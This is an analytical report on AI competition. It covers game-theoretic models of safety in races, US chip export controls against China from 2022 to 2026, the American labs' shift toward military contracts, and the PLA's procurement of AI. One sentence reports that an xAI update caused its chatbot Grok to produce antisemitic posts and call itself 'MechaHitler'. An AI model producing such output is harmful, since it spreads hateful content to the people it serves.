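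Emery-Xu and colleagues concluded that hype can be dangerous, because people who think progress is fast and certain will also think the race is decisive. Their example was the excitement over language models, and they cited experts who expected human-level AI to be decades away. AI has since advanced much faster than such forecasts implied. If progress has also become more predictable, their model now suggests that openness between rivals is riskier than it seemed in 2023.

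They illustrate the results with four historical cases. The missile gap is their example of a race in which a state wrongly believes from private estimates that it is far behind, and the space race after Sputnik is their example of one in which both sides can see that they are close. These cases are weak evidence, because the researchers chose them to fit the four combinations of large or small gaps and public or private knowledge. The United States also responded to the missile gap mainly by building more missiles, rather than by building them less carefully.

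Their account of enmity is more useful. Enmity ($e$) can be high because two states hate each other or because the technology is so powerful that losing would be ruinous. The United States would presumably have run fewer risks to get the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain rather than Germany. But even bitter rivals have little reason to cut corners on a new fighter jet. A high $e$, like a high rivalry coefficient, can therefore reflect either a dominance motive or fear.

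### Safety research that backfires

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a working draft, models a race in which two states make repeated choices. Each state's knowledge of a technology rises randomly over time from level 1 to level 3. In every period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or (once it has reached level 2) deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster. At level 3 the technology is completely safe. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers a state's payoff by $e$, which is less than 1.

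In the draft's low-enmity example, where $e = 0.3$ and one state is ahead, the race becomes more dangerous if researchers cut the most powerful version's chance of causing a disaster from 22% to 16% per attempt. At 22%, both states wait, and if the one behind catches up, they use only the weaker version. The race then has about a 4% chance of ending in disaster. At 16%, both immediately deploy the most powerful version they have, and the chance rises to about 17%. Even at 5% per attempt, the race would still have about a 5% chance of ending in disaster.

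Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. It matters less between bitter enemies, who would deploy the dangerous version anyway. Their real-world example is fully autonomous weapons. Major powers have held back from fielding these weapons partly for fear of terrible mistakes, and a partial improvement in safety could persuade them to go ahead while the danger is still substantial. The draft suggests that researchers sometimes wait to share results until they have reduced the risk a great deal, or work on making a less powerful version attractive. It does not advise against safety research.

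The effect can occur only if a lab is showing some restraint that safety research could undo. A lab that already releases its most capable model would not become more reckless because the model got safer, though it might put the model to riskier uses.

The draft also contradicts the 2013 model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a smaller gap always means less safety. Stafford and colleagues find that when enmity is high and the trailing state is fairly capable, a race with a gap can be more dangerous than a tie. They compare the trailing state to a runner who is too far behind to win honestly but close enough to win by cutting a corner. The results differ partly because catching up in Stafford and colleagues' model brings knowledge that makes the technology safer to use, while capability in the 2013 model brings only speed. The trailing state in their model can also win while still behind,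 which the 2013 model rules out unless that state takes fewer precautions than the leader by more than the gap.

An outsider who wanted to reduce the danger might therefore help the trailing state catch up or help the leader get further ahead, depending on which model is more accurate. Stafford and colleagues prefer reducing enmity, which never raises the risk in either model. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines a bargain in which the trailing state gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

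### Cheaper computing power

Governments and cloud companies can also influence a race through the price of computing power. In the model of Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance, $p$, and safety, $s$:

$$p = B X_p^{\beta}, \qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha}\, p^{-\theta}$$

$X_p$ and $X_s$ are the amounts of computing power used for each. The exponents α and β (alpha and beta) determine how much each improves with more computing power, and $A$ and $B$ are constants. Here $s$ is the odds against a disaster, so $s = 4$ means four to one, or a 20% risk. The important quantity, θ (theta), measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it becomes more powerful.

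If α and β are both 0.5, a developer that quadruples its spending on both performance and safety doubles its performance. If its odds of avoiding a disaster were four to one and θ is 2, they fall to two to one, and the risk rises from 20% to 33%. If θ is 0.5, the odds improve to about 5.7 to one and the risk falls to 15%. The odds stay the same when θ = α/β, which is 1 here. When two identical developers compete, cheaper computing power makes a disaster less likely if θ is below α/β and more likely if it is above.

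A very large subsidy for one developer can make a disaster as unlikely as the funder wants, because nobody else can compete and the favoured developer can spend its cheap computing power on safety. A small subsidy can make a disaster more likely, even if it goes to the more careful developer, because the other may cut corners to keep up. When being careful means fearing a disaster more, it is often better to subsidise the less careful developer, because it feels less pressure to race once it is ahead and its careful rival does not cut safety much in response.

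Jensen and colleagues solved the model on a computer for many settings and reported patterns that held throughout, but they did not prove these results. The result about very large subsidies also holds only if the prize for winning is fixed. If a developer wants ever more powerful AI for its own sake, it may not turn to safety even when it is far ahead.

### When regulation helps

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, use evolutionary game theory to simulate 100 developers who tend to copy whichever strategy is doing well, instead of assuming that they calculate their best move. The developers race in pairs, over many rounds, for a large prize. A careful developer pays a small cost and moves at speed 1. A careless one moves at a higher speed $v$ but has probability $r$ of losing everything it has gained.

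When the prize is large and near, the small costs hardly matter. Count what a careful developer earns against another careful one as 1. Against a careless one it earns nothing, because it arrives too late. Two careless developers earn $v(1-r)$ each, and a careless one facing a careful one takes the whole prize and earns $2v(1-r)$. Developers are therefore better off as a group if everyone is careful when

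$$v(1-r) < 1, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad r > 1 - \frac{1}{v}$$

However, copying favours careful developers only if they do better than the other type when the population is split evenly between the two. That requires $1 > 3v(1-r)$, or $r > 1 - 1/(3v)$.

If carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers learn to be careful without being told. Between 33% and 78%, they become careless even though they would all be better off being careful, and regulation helps. Below 33%, Han and colleagues think regulation does harm by slowing useful innovation. More competitors widen the range in which regulation helps, because one careless developer can beat the rest.

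The lower threshold is much too high for a technology that could cause a catastrophe. Han and colleagues measure social welfare as the average payoff of the developers, and a disaster only takes away the developers' gains. They found that the thresholds for a short race stay the same when the competitors share the loss, but they do not count harm to anyone else. By this standard, society should welcome a race with a 30% chance of disaster. If they counted harm to the public, regulation would start to help at a lower level of risk.

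The timescale also matters. When the prize is far off, developers depend on what they earn in each round, and careful ones tend to do better. Han and colleagues find that in some long races developers would do better if they were less cautious, so a regulator should encourage them to take risks.

A regulator rarely knows the risk or the timescale in advance. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which careful developers can punish careless ones by slowing them down, or reward other careful ones by speeding them up. Punishment is usually better at stopping dangerous behaviour, but strong punishment also suppresses risks that are worth taking in the model. Rewards avoid this problem, so the researchers recommend them when the size of the risk is unknown.

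Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, propose letting developers choose whether to sign a binding promise to be careful. Only those who sign and then cheat face a penalty. Signatories are careful with each other and careless with anyone who refuses to sign, so refusing brings no advantage over them. In the simulations, this works about as well as a regulator who knows the risk. The scheme needs someone who can detect cheating and impose a large enough penalty. If penalties are weak, some developers still sign and cheat.

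### Safety that improves the product

Nearly all of these models assume that safety slows a developer down. One objection is that customers will not buy unreliable AI, so some safety work also helps a lab compete. A commenter on the forum LessWrong raised this against the 2013 model in a discussion called *ai arms race*. Jensen and colleagues allow for this possibility by letting θ be zero or negative. They give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe. They also cite a 2022 finding by Bai and colleagues that language models trained to be helpful and ones trained to be harmless improved in similar ways as they grew larger.

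If the reply is right, much of the advice changes. When θ is low enough, cheaper computing power makes everyone safer, and evenly matched developers keep their standards up. Helping the weaker developer can then be safer than helping the stronger one. Jensen and colleagues recommend the opposite when θ is high.

The reply works best for faults that customers notice, because a business will drop a model that ignores instructions or invents figures. A business cannot easily tell whether a model has a tiny chance of causing a catastrophe, and most of the damage would fall on other people. Jensen and colleagues point out that even with self-driving cars, the conflict returns once the car is on sale, because the company must decide whether to let it drive itself only on highways or also on city streets.

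Han and colleagues compare AI with vaccines. A vaccine company that cuts corners in its trials may never collect the prize, because it has to show that its product is safe before regulators will approve it. An AI developer can usually release its product and profit without first showing that it is safe. Safety work helps a company win when someone checks for it before the sale, so the size of θ depends on the law as well as the technology.

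### Several dangers, repeated choices and divided states

In the 2013 model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but in reality a lab that comes second can also release a dangerous system. If two labs each have an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 19%. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions count for up to half of overall safety. Both sides then become less careful, because each bears the full burden of its own precautions while overall safety depends partly on its rival.

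Letting competitors choose repeatedly does not always produce the restraint Jervis expected. Han and colleagues tested starting carefully and then copying the rival's last move. This strategy did better than always being careful in a long race where careless work often goes undetected, but no better in a short race, because retaliation cannot make up for the rival's early lead.

These models all treat a state or company as a single decision-maker. Emery-Xu and colleagues come closest to modelling what happens inside a state by assuming that democracies are more averse to disasters than autocracies are. They find that a democracy takes fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy. But their model still gives each state one set of preferences. In practice, groups within a state or company can disagree. The US Air Force gave higher missile estimates than the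 Army and Navy, and Google's staff opposed a contract that its executives wanted.

These divisions can keep a race going after the reason for it has gone. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. In their model, a state whose only rival has dropped out has no reason to take any risk. A model that treats the United States as a single player also cannot represent OpenAI and Google DeepMind cutting safety to beat each other, which could raise the danger without putting the United States further ahead of China.

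## Chip controls and the labs' turn to defence work, 2022 to 2025

A country that controls something its rival needs can slow the rival down, an option most of these models leave out. The United States tried to slow China's AI industry this way in October 2022, when the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Over the next three years, the leading American labs loosened or dropped their limits on military work, and a new administration declared dominance in AI its aim.

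### The October 2022 rules

Labs train frontier models on thousands of specialised chips that constantly exchange data. In 2022 the American company Nvidia accounted for 95% of AI chip sales in China, according to an estimate cited in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, a paper by Gregory Allen for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The new rules required a licence to sell China any chip that could both carry out at least 300 trillion operations a second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Officials would normally refuse the licence. China could still buy fast processors that work alone, such as those in games consoles.

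Because a ban on chip sales alone would have given China's chip designers a large captive market, the Commerce Department also restricted chip design software, chipmaking machines and the parts for those machines. The rules also applied to foreign factories. A Taiwanese company that made an advanced AI chip for a Chinese customer risked losing access to the American machines it depended on.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, gave the official reasons for the chip controls in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*. It said China used advanced chips to develop weapons of mass destruction, speed up military decisions, improve autonomous military systems and commit human rights abuses.

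Civilian buyers lost access as well, partly because a narrower ban had failed. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best processors to a Chinese military university. According to Allen, the university got the processors through shell companies and went on building some of the world's leading supercomputers. China also has a policy of "military-civil fusion", meant to give its armed forces access to the best commercial technology. American officials concluded that they could not target China's army without also hitting its technology companies, so to Beijing the controls looked much like an attack on the Chinese economy.

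### A lead with no upper limit

CSIS quotes Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, as saying that the United States used to try to stay "only a couple of generations ahead". He said it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced chips.

Allen expected officials to leave the performance threshold where it was while chips elsewhere improved. If the best chips doubled in speed every two years, for example, a buyer stuck at the threshold would have half the speed of the best after two years and an eighth after six. The restrictions on chipmaking machines went further. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, had just begun mass production with 14-nanometre technology, eight years after Intel. The United States cut off equipment for that production line, including older equipment, and Allen thought it was trying to shut the line down.

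The controls cost Nvidia Chinese sales, so they made sense only if the United States cared about China's capability as well as its own. In the rivalry formula of Catalini and colleagues, a control that lowers American capability by 0.02 and Chinese capability by 0.1 improves the American score if $\psi$ is above 0.2. Sullivan's goal had no upper limit, so China had little reason to think that its own restraint would end the controls.

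### Three years of revisions

Companies found ways around the rules, and the government kept changing them. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes the main changes up to September 2025.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | New measures of processing power bring in chips that Nvidia had modified for China |
| December 2024 | Controls extend to high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking machines, and 140 Chinese entities join the list of restricted buyers |
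| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule proposes licences for advanced chips worldwide |
| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence to sell China its H20 chip |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule |
| August 2025 | The government allows sales of the H20 and a similar AMD chip in return for 15% of the proceeds |
| December 2025 | President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell China the more powerful H200 |

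Nvidia first got around the rules by cutting the connection speed of two chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and selling them to China as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek used the H800 for the models that alarmed American investors in January 2025. After the 2023 revision stopped those sales, Nvidia designed the H20, which had less processing power but plenty of memory and was well suited to running finished models.

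The AI Diffusion Rule was meant to stop China from getting computing power through other countries. It exempted 18 close partners, capped the computing power that most other countries could import, and kept the near-total ban on China, Russia and North Korea. It also controlled the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of the most advanced closed American models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recounts that the Trump administration withdrew the rule before its main obligations applied and did not replace it.

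In 2025 the United States also began using the controls in trade negotiations. In July it stopped requiring licences for chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets. Some former officials objected to exchanging national security decisions for trade concessions or revenue. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Constitution forbids federal taxes on exports, which made the 15% payment legally doubtful.

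The December decision went furthest. The H200 was Nvidia's second-best AI chip, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury reports that the government would take 25%, and that in January 2026 officials began judging applications case by case instead of presuming they would refuse them. This was closer to the old aim of staying a generation or two ahead than to Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead. Supporters of such sales hoped to keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers. But the newsletter AI Central reports that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China by April 2026, because Beijing was steering buyers to Chinese chips.

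### Did the controls slow China?

The chip controls have kept China short of computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026 while Nvidia makes 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also far more powerful. Its output would equal the computing power of about 23 million of its older H100 chips, and Huawei's would equal about 880,000, less than 4% as much. Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. If it had only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

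The Council on Foreign Relations argued that Huawei would remain far behind even if it made 800,000 AI chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate. Epoch now thinks Huawei did make that many. However, Huawei's main chip that year contained processors made in Taiwan and memory from South Korean companies, and Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of both. Because the export controls failed to keep these parts out of China, Huawei's output makes China's own chip industry look stronger than it was.

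There is also evidence that the controls helped that industry. Chinese companies used to prefer foreign chips despite decades of government pressure to buy local ones. According to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, the risk of losing foreign supplies gave them a reason of their own to switch. Chinese manufacturers' share of the domestic market for chipmaking machines rose from 10–15% before the controls to 35% by 2025. By one forecast, Chinese suppliers will have half of the country's AI chip market in 2026.

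Market shares can mislead because Chinese suppliers gain share automatically when foreign ones have to leave, even if the country ends up with fewer chips. Many of the gains in machinery were probably in equipment for older types of chip. China's drive for self-sufficiency also began long before the controls, with an estimated $150 billion of public money since 2014. China aimed to supply 70% of its own chips by 2025 and reached about 30%.

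The shortage may have changed how Chinese developers work. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) counted how often developers copied open-source language-model projects to build on them. Around major American policy announcements, weekly copies rose by 0.143 per Chinese project and 0.012 per American project. Chinese research also shifted towards methods that need less computing power. The timing is consistent with a response to the controls but does not prove one, because China was already promoting open-source software before 2022.

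Historical studies cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* found no substantial evidence that Cold War export controls had much effect on Soviet technology. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* supports the chip controls but says they can "at best slow and disrupt" China's efforts to smuggle chips and build its own.

The controls may therefore have slowed China for several years while making it more self-sufficient later. Whether that benefits the United States on balance depends largely on when the most important AI systems arrive. If they arrive before 2030, a chip shortage in China in the 2020s could matter more than anything its chip industry does afterwards. A longer wait would favour China. The American labs could also use the extra time to work on safety, but only if they did not use it to race each other.

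### The labs change their rules

Six years after its staff revolted over Project Maven, Google still had a pledge not to build weapons, and other labs had their own restrictions. Between January 2024 and February 2025, four leading American developers relaxed their rules or made exceptions to them.

OpenAI was the first of the labs to turn towards defence work. Until 10 January 2024 its usage policy banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) reported that the new policy still barred users from acting to "develop or use weapons" but no longer mentioned the military. A spokesperson said OpenAI wanted clearer, more universal principles and hoped to pursue national security work that fitted its mission, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies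 AI, thought the change could let OpenAI support military operations as long as its product was not itself a weapon.

Anthropic made exceptions by contract. In June 2024 it said selected agencies could use its Claude models for "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis", including early warning of military activity. It argued such warnings could give diplomats time to prevent a conflict. It kept its bans on the "design or use of weapons", disinformation, censorship and malicious cyber operations.

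In November Anthropic and Palantir announced that American intelligence and defence agencies could use Claude on Palantir's classified systems. Its uses included searching large amounts of data for patterns, reviewing documents and helping officials make urgent decisions. Anthropic's head of sales spoke of "responsible AI" and better intelligence analysis, while Palantir's technology chief promised the United States and its allies an "asymmetric AI advantage". Anthropic later widened its exceptions. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), it planned to let customers such as the Defense Department use Claude in cyber operations, with a person involved in decisions.

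In November 2024 Meta also made an exception to the ban on military uses in its licence for Llama, a family of models that anyone could download. Clegg (2024), Meta's president of global affairs, announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that American defence agencies and their contractors could now use the models. One contractor, Scale AI, was adapting Llama to help plan operations and find adversaries' weaknesses. Clegg argued that the world would settle on one open standard for AI and that it should be American, not Chinese.

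Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Chinese researchers had adapted an older Llama model for military use. PhoneArena's *Meta is letting the US military access its AI models* reports that Meta called that use "unauthorized". Meta could not easily enforce its ban on military use once people had downloaded the model, so the ban mainly restricted those who chose to follow it, including American contractors. Meta's *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025) extended the offer abroad and described the company's work with Anduril, a weapons company, on wearable equipment for soldiers.

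OpenAI began working with Anduril in December 2024. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024), the companies would train OpenAI's models on Anduril's drone data to help detect, assess and respond to attacks. Sam Altman said in Anduril's announcement (2024) that the work would protect American military personnel and help ensure that AI "upholds democratic values". SpaceDaily reports that the companies also wanted to help the United States keep an edge over China. The project is close to what Suchman predicted, because a model that spots an incoming drone can be essential to shooting it down even though the model is not itself a weapon.

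Google removed its pledges on weapons and surveillance on 4 February 2025. In their place it promised "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. In a blog post explaining the change, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, described a global competition for AI leadership and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development". The oversight promise is harder to check against a contract than a ban on weapons, because Google decides what counts as "appropriate".

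### Dominance becomes official policy

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Three days later he signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave officials 180 days to write a plan.

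The resulting AI Action Plan of July 2025 declared that the United States was in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The administration expected the country with the largest AI industry to set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. The plan called for less regulation, faster approval of data centres, wider military use of AI and exports of complete American systems, from chips to software, to allies. It spoke of dominance more openly than Biden's policy had, although Sullivan had already sought the largest possible lead. The two administrations differed more over method. Biden's officials mainly tried to keep advanced chips from China, while Trump's combined restrictions with efforts to make other countries depend on American technology.

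In the plan, officials also admitted that scientists poorly understood the inner workings of frontier models, which made the models hard to rely on in defence. They recommended a research programme, led by DARPA, on interpreting models, controlling them and making them more robust. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was to work with the labs to test frontier models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It was also to examine Chinese models.

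These instructions were for government agencies and did not require any lab to pass a test before releasing a model. They treated safety largely as a condition for using AI successfully and keeping it from enemies. The plan did not propose slowing development if the tests went badly. It therefore did little to relieve the competitive pressure on safety.

### The July 2025 contracts

Nine days before the plan appeared, the Pentagon announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the companies would develop "agentic" workflows, in which AI systems carry out multi-step tasks rather than only answering questions. The Pentagon did not specify the missions, but it had previously expressed interest in using AI for intelligence analysis, campaign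 planning, logistics and data collection. Its chief AI officer said the new work would cover both warfighting and office systems.

The agreements gave the Pentagon four competing suppliers and gave each lab a reason to worry about losing ground to the other three. A safety failure shortly before the announcement did not disqualify xAI. An update had caused its chatbot Grok to produce antisemitic posts and call itself "MechaHitler".

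### Why did the labs change course?

Immediate revenue explains little of the labs' turn to defence work. The $200 million was only a ceiling, and it was small compared with the billions the labs were raising from private investors. In August 2025 Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1, and OpenAI made a similar offer to federal agencies. Meta let people download Llama for free. Palazzolo, in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*, saw OpenAI's new policy as a way into a lucrative defence market, and the companies may have expected much larger contracts later, as Google's sales team had with Maven.

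Political protection explains some of the changes better than others. A lab that helps the armed forces has allies in government when officials consider new regulation. Meta particularly needed goodwill after the report about Llama and the Chinese military, and Google changed its principles two weeks after Trump took office. But OpenAI and Anthropic first changed their rules well before the November 2024 election, so they were not simply adapting to Trump. Good relations with the government also proved unreliable, since Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in 2026 over the terms of military use.

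Most of the companies cited China or the need for democracies to lead. Such statements are weak evidence of conviction because they appeal to officials and companies lose nothing by making them. Giving up revenue is stronger evidence. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies with majority Chinese ownership, and an executive told the Financial Times this would cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. The decision also pleased Washington and denied potential rivals the use of Claude, but it suggests that Anthropic's concern about China was more than a sales pitch. Clegg's argument is harder to assess because Meta would have profited from an American open standard based on Llama.

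The war in Ukraine probably influenced the chip controls more than it influenced the labs. The NZ Herald reported in 2022 that Russia's invasion had made a Chinese attack on Taiwan seem more real to American officials, who had also tested powerful economic measures against Russia. Among the labs' projects, OpenAI's work with Anduril has the clearest link to the war. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Partners With Anduril to Build AI for Anti-Drone Systems* (2024) notes that drones had become central to modern warfare. The war may have made defence work more acceptable to engineers, but the companies put much more weight on China when they explained that work publicly.

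Competition between the labs probably also contributed to these policy changes. When Google left Maven in 2018, the Pentagon turned to other kinds of contractor rather than another frontier lab. By late 2024, a lab that refused military work would have left it to direct rivals. Each change of policy therefore made the next easier to justify, even for executives who would have preferred that no lab took part.

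## China's aims and military AI, 2017 to 2026

American officials and labs often justified their moves towards military AI by pointing to China. The Chinese government set out its ambitions in the New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan aimed for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some AI technologies by 2025, and become the main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan.

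In the plan, the State Council, China's cabinet, called AI a "new focus of international competition". It observed that developed countries were already using AI strategies to protect their national security, and it wanted a first-mover advantage for China. But most of the plan concerns research, factories, hospitals, farms, courts and cities. The section on the armed forces is a single paragraph, which calls for AI to support command decisions, war-gaming and equipment, for civilian researchers to join defence projects, and for defence technology to be put to civilian use.

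The 2025 goal was so loose that China has arguably met it. In testimony to Congress, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution said that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan, 2026). In the plan, however, China also admitted that it was weak in high-end chips, and it still is.

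### Military-civil fusion

China's leaders have tried to link military and civilian industry since at least 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms companies to make civilian goods. Military-civil fusion, which Hu Jintao introduced in 2007 and Xi Jinping made central to his defence policy, puts more emphasis on bringing civilian technology into the People's Liberation Army (PLA). It also aims to expose an inefficient state arms industry to competition.

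For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 public notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. Of the top 15 suppliers, 11 were state-owned companies or defence-linked research institutes. But nearly three-quarters of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts were companies that reported no state ownership, and most of those companies were founded after 2010. The PLA has therefore added new suppliers while keeping its old ones. McFaul and colleagues could not tell whether the fusion policy caused this change, and they think many of the new suppliers have undisclosed ties to the state.

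### Intelligentised warfare

Chinese leaders describe modernising their forces in three stages. Mechanisation brings in machinery, informatisation adds networks and data, and intelligentisation adds AI. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) explains the doctrine behind the last stage. The PLA plans to paralyse an opponent by striking its sensors, communications and command posts, and wants AI to find the weak points and speed up the strikes. Robert Work had wanted to put AI into America's own sensor, communications and command networks as part of the Third Offset.

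The PLA also doubts its officers' judgement and hopes software can compensate for it. Its newspaper has insisted for years that AI cannot replace commanders. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, thinks the PLA may no longer be able to keep that promise.

Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA made to suppliers in 2023 and 2024. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once from over 200 miles away. Another was for a library of fake video and audio that drew on material in at least ten languages. Other units wanted software to predict political events from news and social media, or to pick out submarines in sonar data.

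The researchers found no requests for major weapons. Most budgets were small, and suppliers often had only three to six months to deliver, so many projects were probably experiments. The requests do not show which projects worked or entered service.

### Chinese models in military systems

By 2025 PLA units were asking for commercial models by name. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes one request for a DeepSeek model that could translate documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another unit wanted DeepSeek to help command a group of unmanned vehicles. A third wanted a cyber training range where DeepSeek and other models would support "intelligent attack". One PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which the United States had banned from sale to China, for research with models from DeepSeek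 and Alibaba.

The PLA later asked for a wider range of models. In a review that The Jerusalem Post published in October 2025, Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes a PLA notice from May 2026 that named DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and models from MiniMax. The models had to run on a military network with no internet connection, where the PLA would use them to develop software and AI agents.

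IANS took these records from an investigation by two committees of the US House of Representatives. The committees also reported that people linked to a PLA cyber-intelligence unit had repeatedly visited the AI developer Zhipu. From these visits the committees inferred, with "moderate confidence", that the unit and Zhipu were in regular contact, but they did not say what the visitors discussed. They identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. The committees' Republican chairmen wanted tighter limits on Chinese models, which gave them a reason to emphasise military links. The purchasing notices are stronger evidence because they came from the PLA itself.

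Anyone can download open-weight models such as Kimi, however, so an army can use them without the developer's help or knowledge, as happened with Meta's Llama. A notice that names Kimi therefore does not show that Moonshot works for the PLA. Recorded Future (2025), a company that analyses security threats, judged that the PLA was very likely using models from Meta and OpenAI, as well as Chinese ones, for intelligence work.

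Labs that keep their weights secret are not fully protected either. A Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, carried in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that military researchers had trained their own systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. This technique, called distillation, requires only a model's answers, not its weights.

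There is less evidence about finished weapons. In February 2025 the state arms company Norinco unveiled the P60, a vehicle that uses DeepSeek's AI and can carry out support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour. About two dozen of the tenders and patents Reuters saw involved drones that could recognise and track targets or fly in formation with little human help. The PLA has also asked for robot dogs that scout in packs. Reuters could not establish whether suppliers had built all of these products.

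Some of the performance claims are hard to believe. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. They said human planners would have needed 48 hours, which would mean assessing a new scenario about every 17 seconds for two days without a break.

As far as McFaul and Bresnick know, China's most capable models come from commercial labs, not the government. The PLA mostly seems to adapt models that these labs built for civilian customers. It does want AI, but there is little sign that its demand drives Chinese labs towards the frontier.

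### What the defence budget shows

China's official defence budget for 2024 was about 1.67 trillion yuan, or $232 billion. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated actual military spending that year at $314 billion, and the Pentagon put it at $330–450 billion. These estimates are higher because they include items the official budget omits, such as the paramilitary police and some weapons research. The official budget grew by 7.2% in 2024, when Chinese inflation was close to zero. By Michael Wallace's definition, that is faster than normal but too slow for an arms race.

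None of these totals separates out AI. The contracts that McFaul and colleagues found were worth $535.5 million over two years, or about a thousandth of the official budgets for the period. That figure greatly understates the PLA's AI spending, because it excludes secret contracts and the 767 public notices that gave no price.

Even a complete list of contracts would be hard to interpret. The PLA can download an open-weight model for free after a civilian company has paid to train it, and the price of a drone does not show how much was spent on software. The trend is a little more informative. The PLA published 1,039 award notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, and the value of the contracts rose by 12.5%.

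### Is China racing to the same goal?

Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy and are not trying to achieve AGI. A national programme called AI Plus promotes the use of AI in manufacturing, health care, scientific research and government. In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), Chan called the Chinese "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". The spending figures are consistent with his account. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American technology companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

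But China may be spending less because it has to. Chan himself attributes its focus on efficiency and wide adoption partly to shortages of chips and capital. A government that expects to lose a contest over computing power has good reason to compete in other ways, but it might enter that contest if it had more chips. China's current priorities are therefore weak evidence of what it would do without these shortages.

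Statements from Chinese labs support the view that China is in the same race. Chan concedes that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about achieving AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described it in 2025 as the company's main objective. State support for chipmaking also matters, because better chips would help labs pursue AGI even if officials do not share that objective. Chan compares China's effort to make its own chips to the Manhattan Project, and the latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome export controls.

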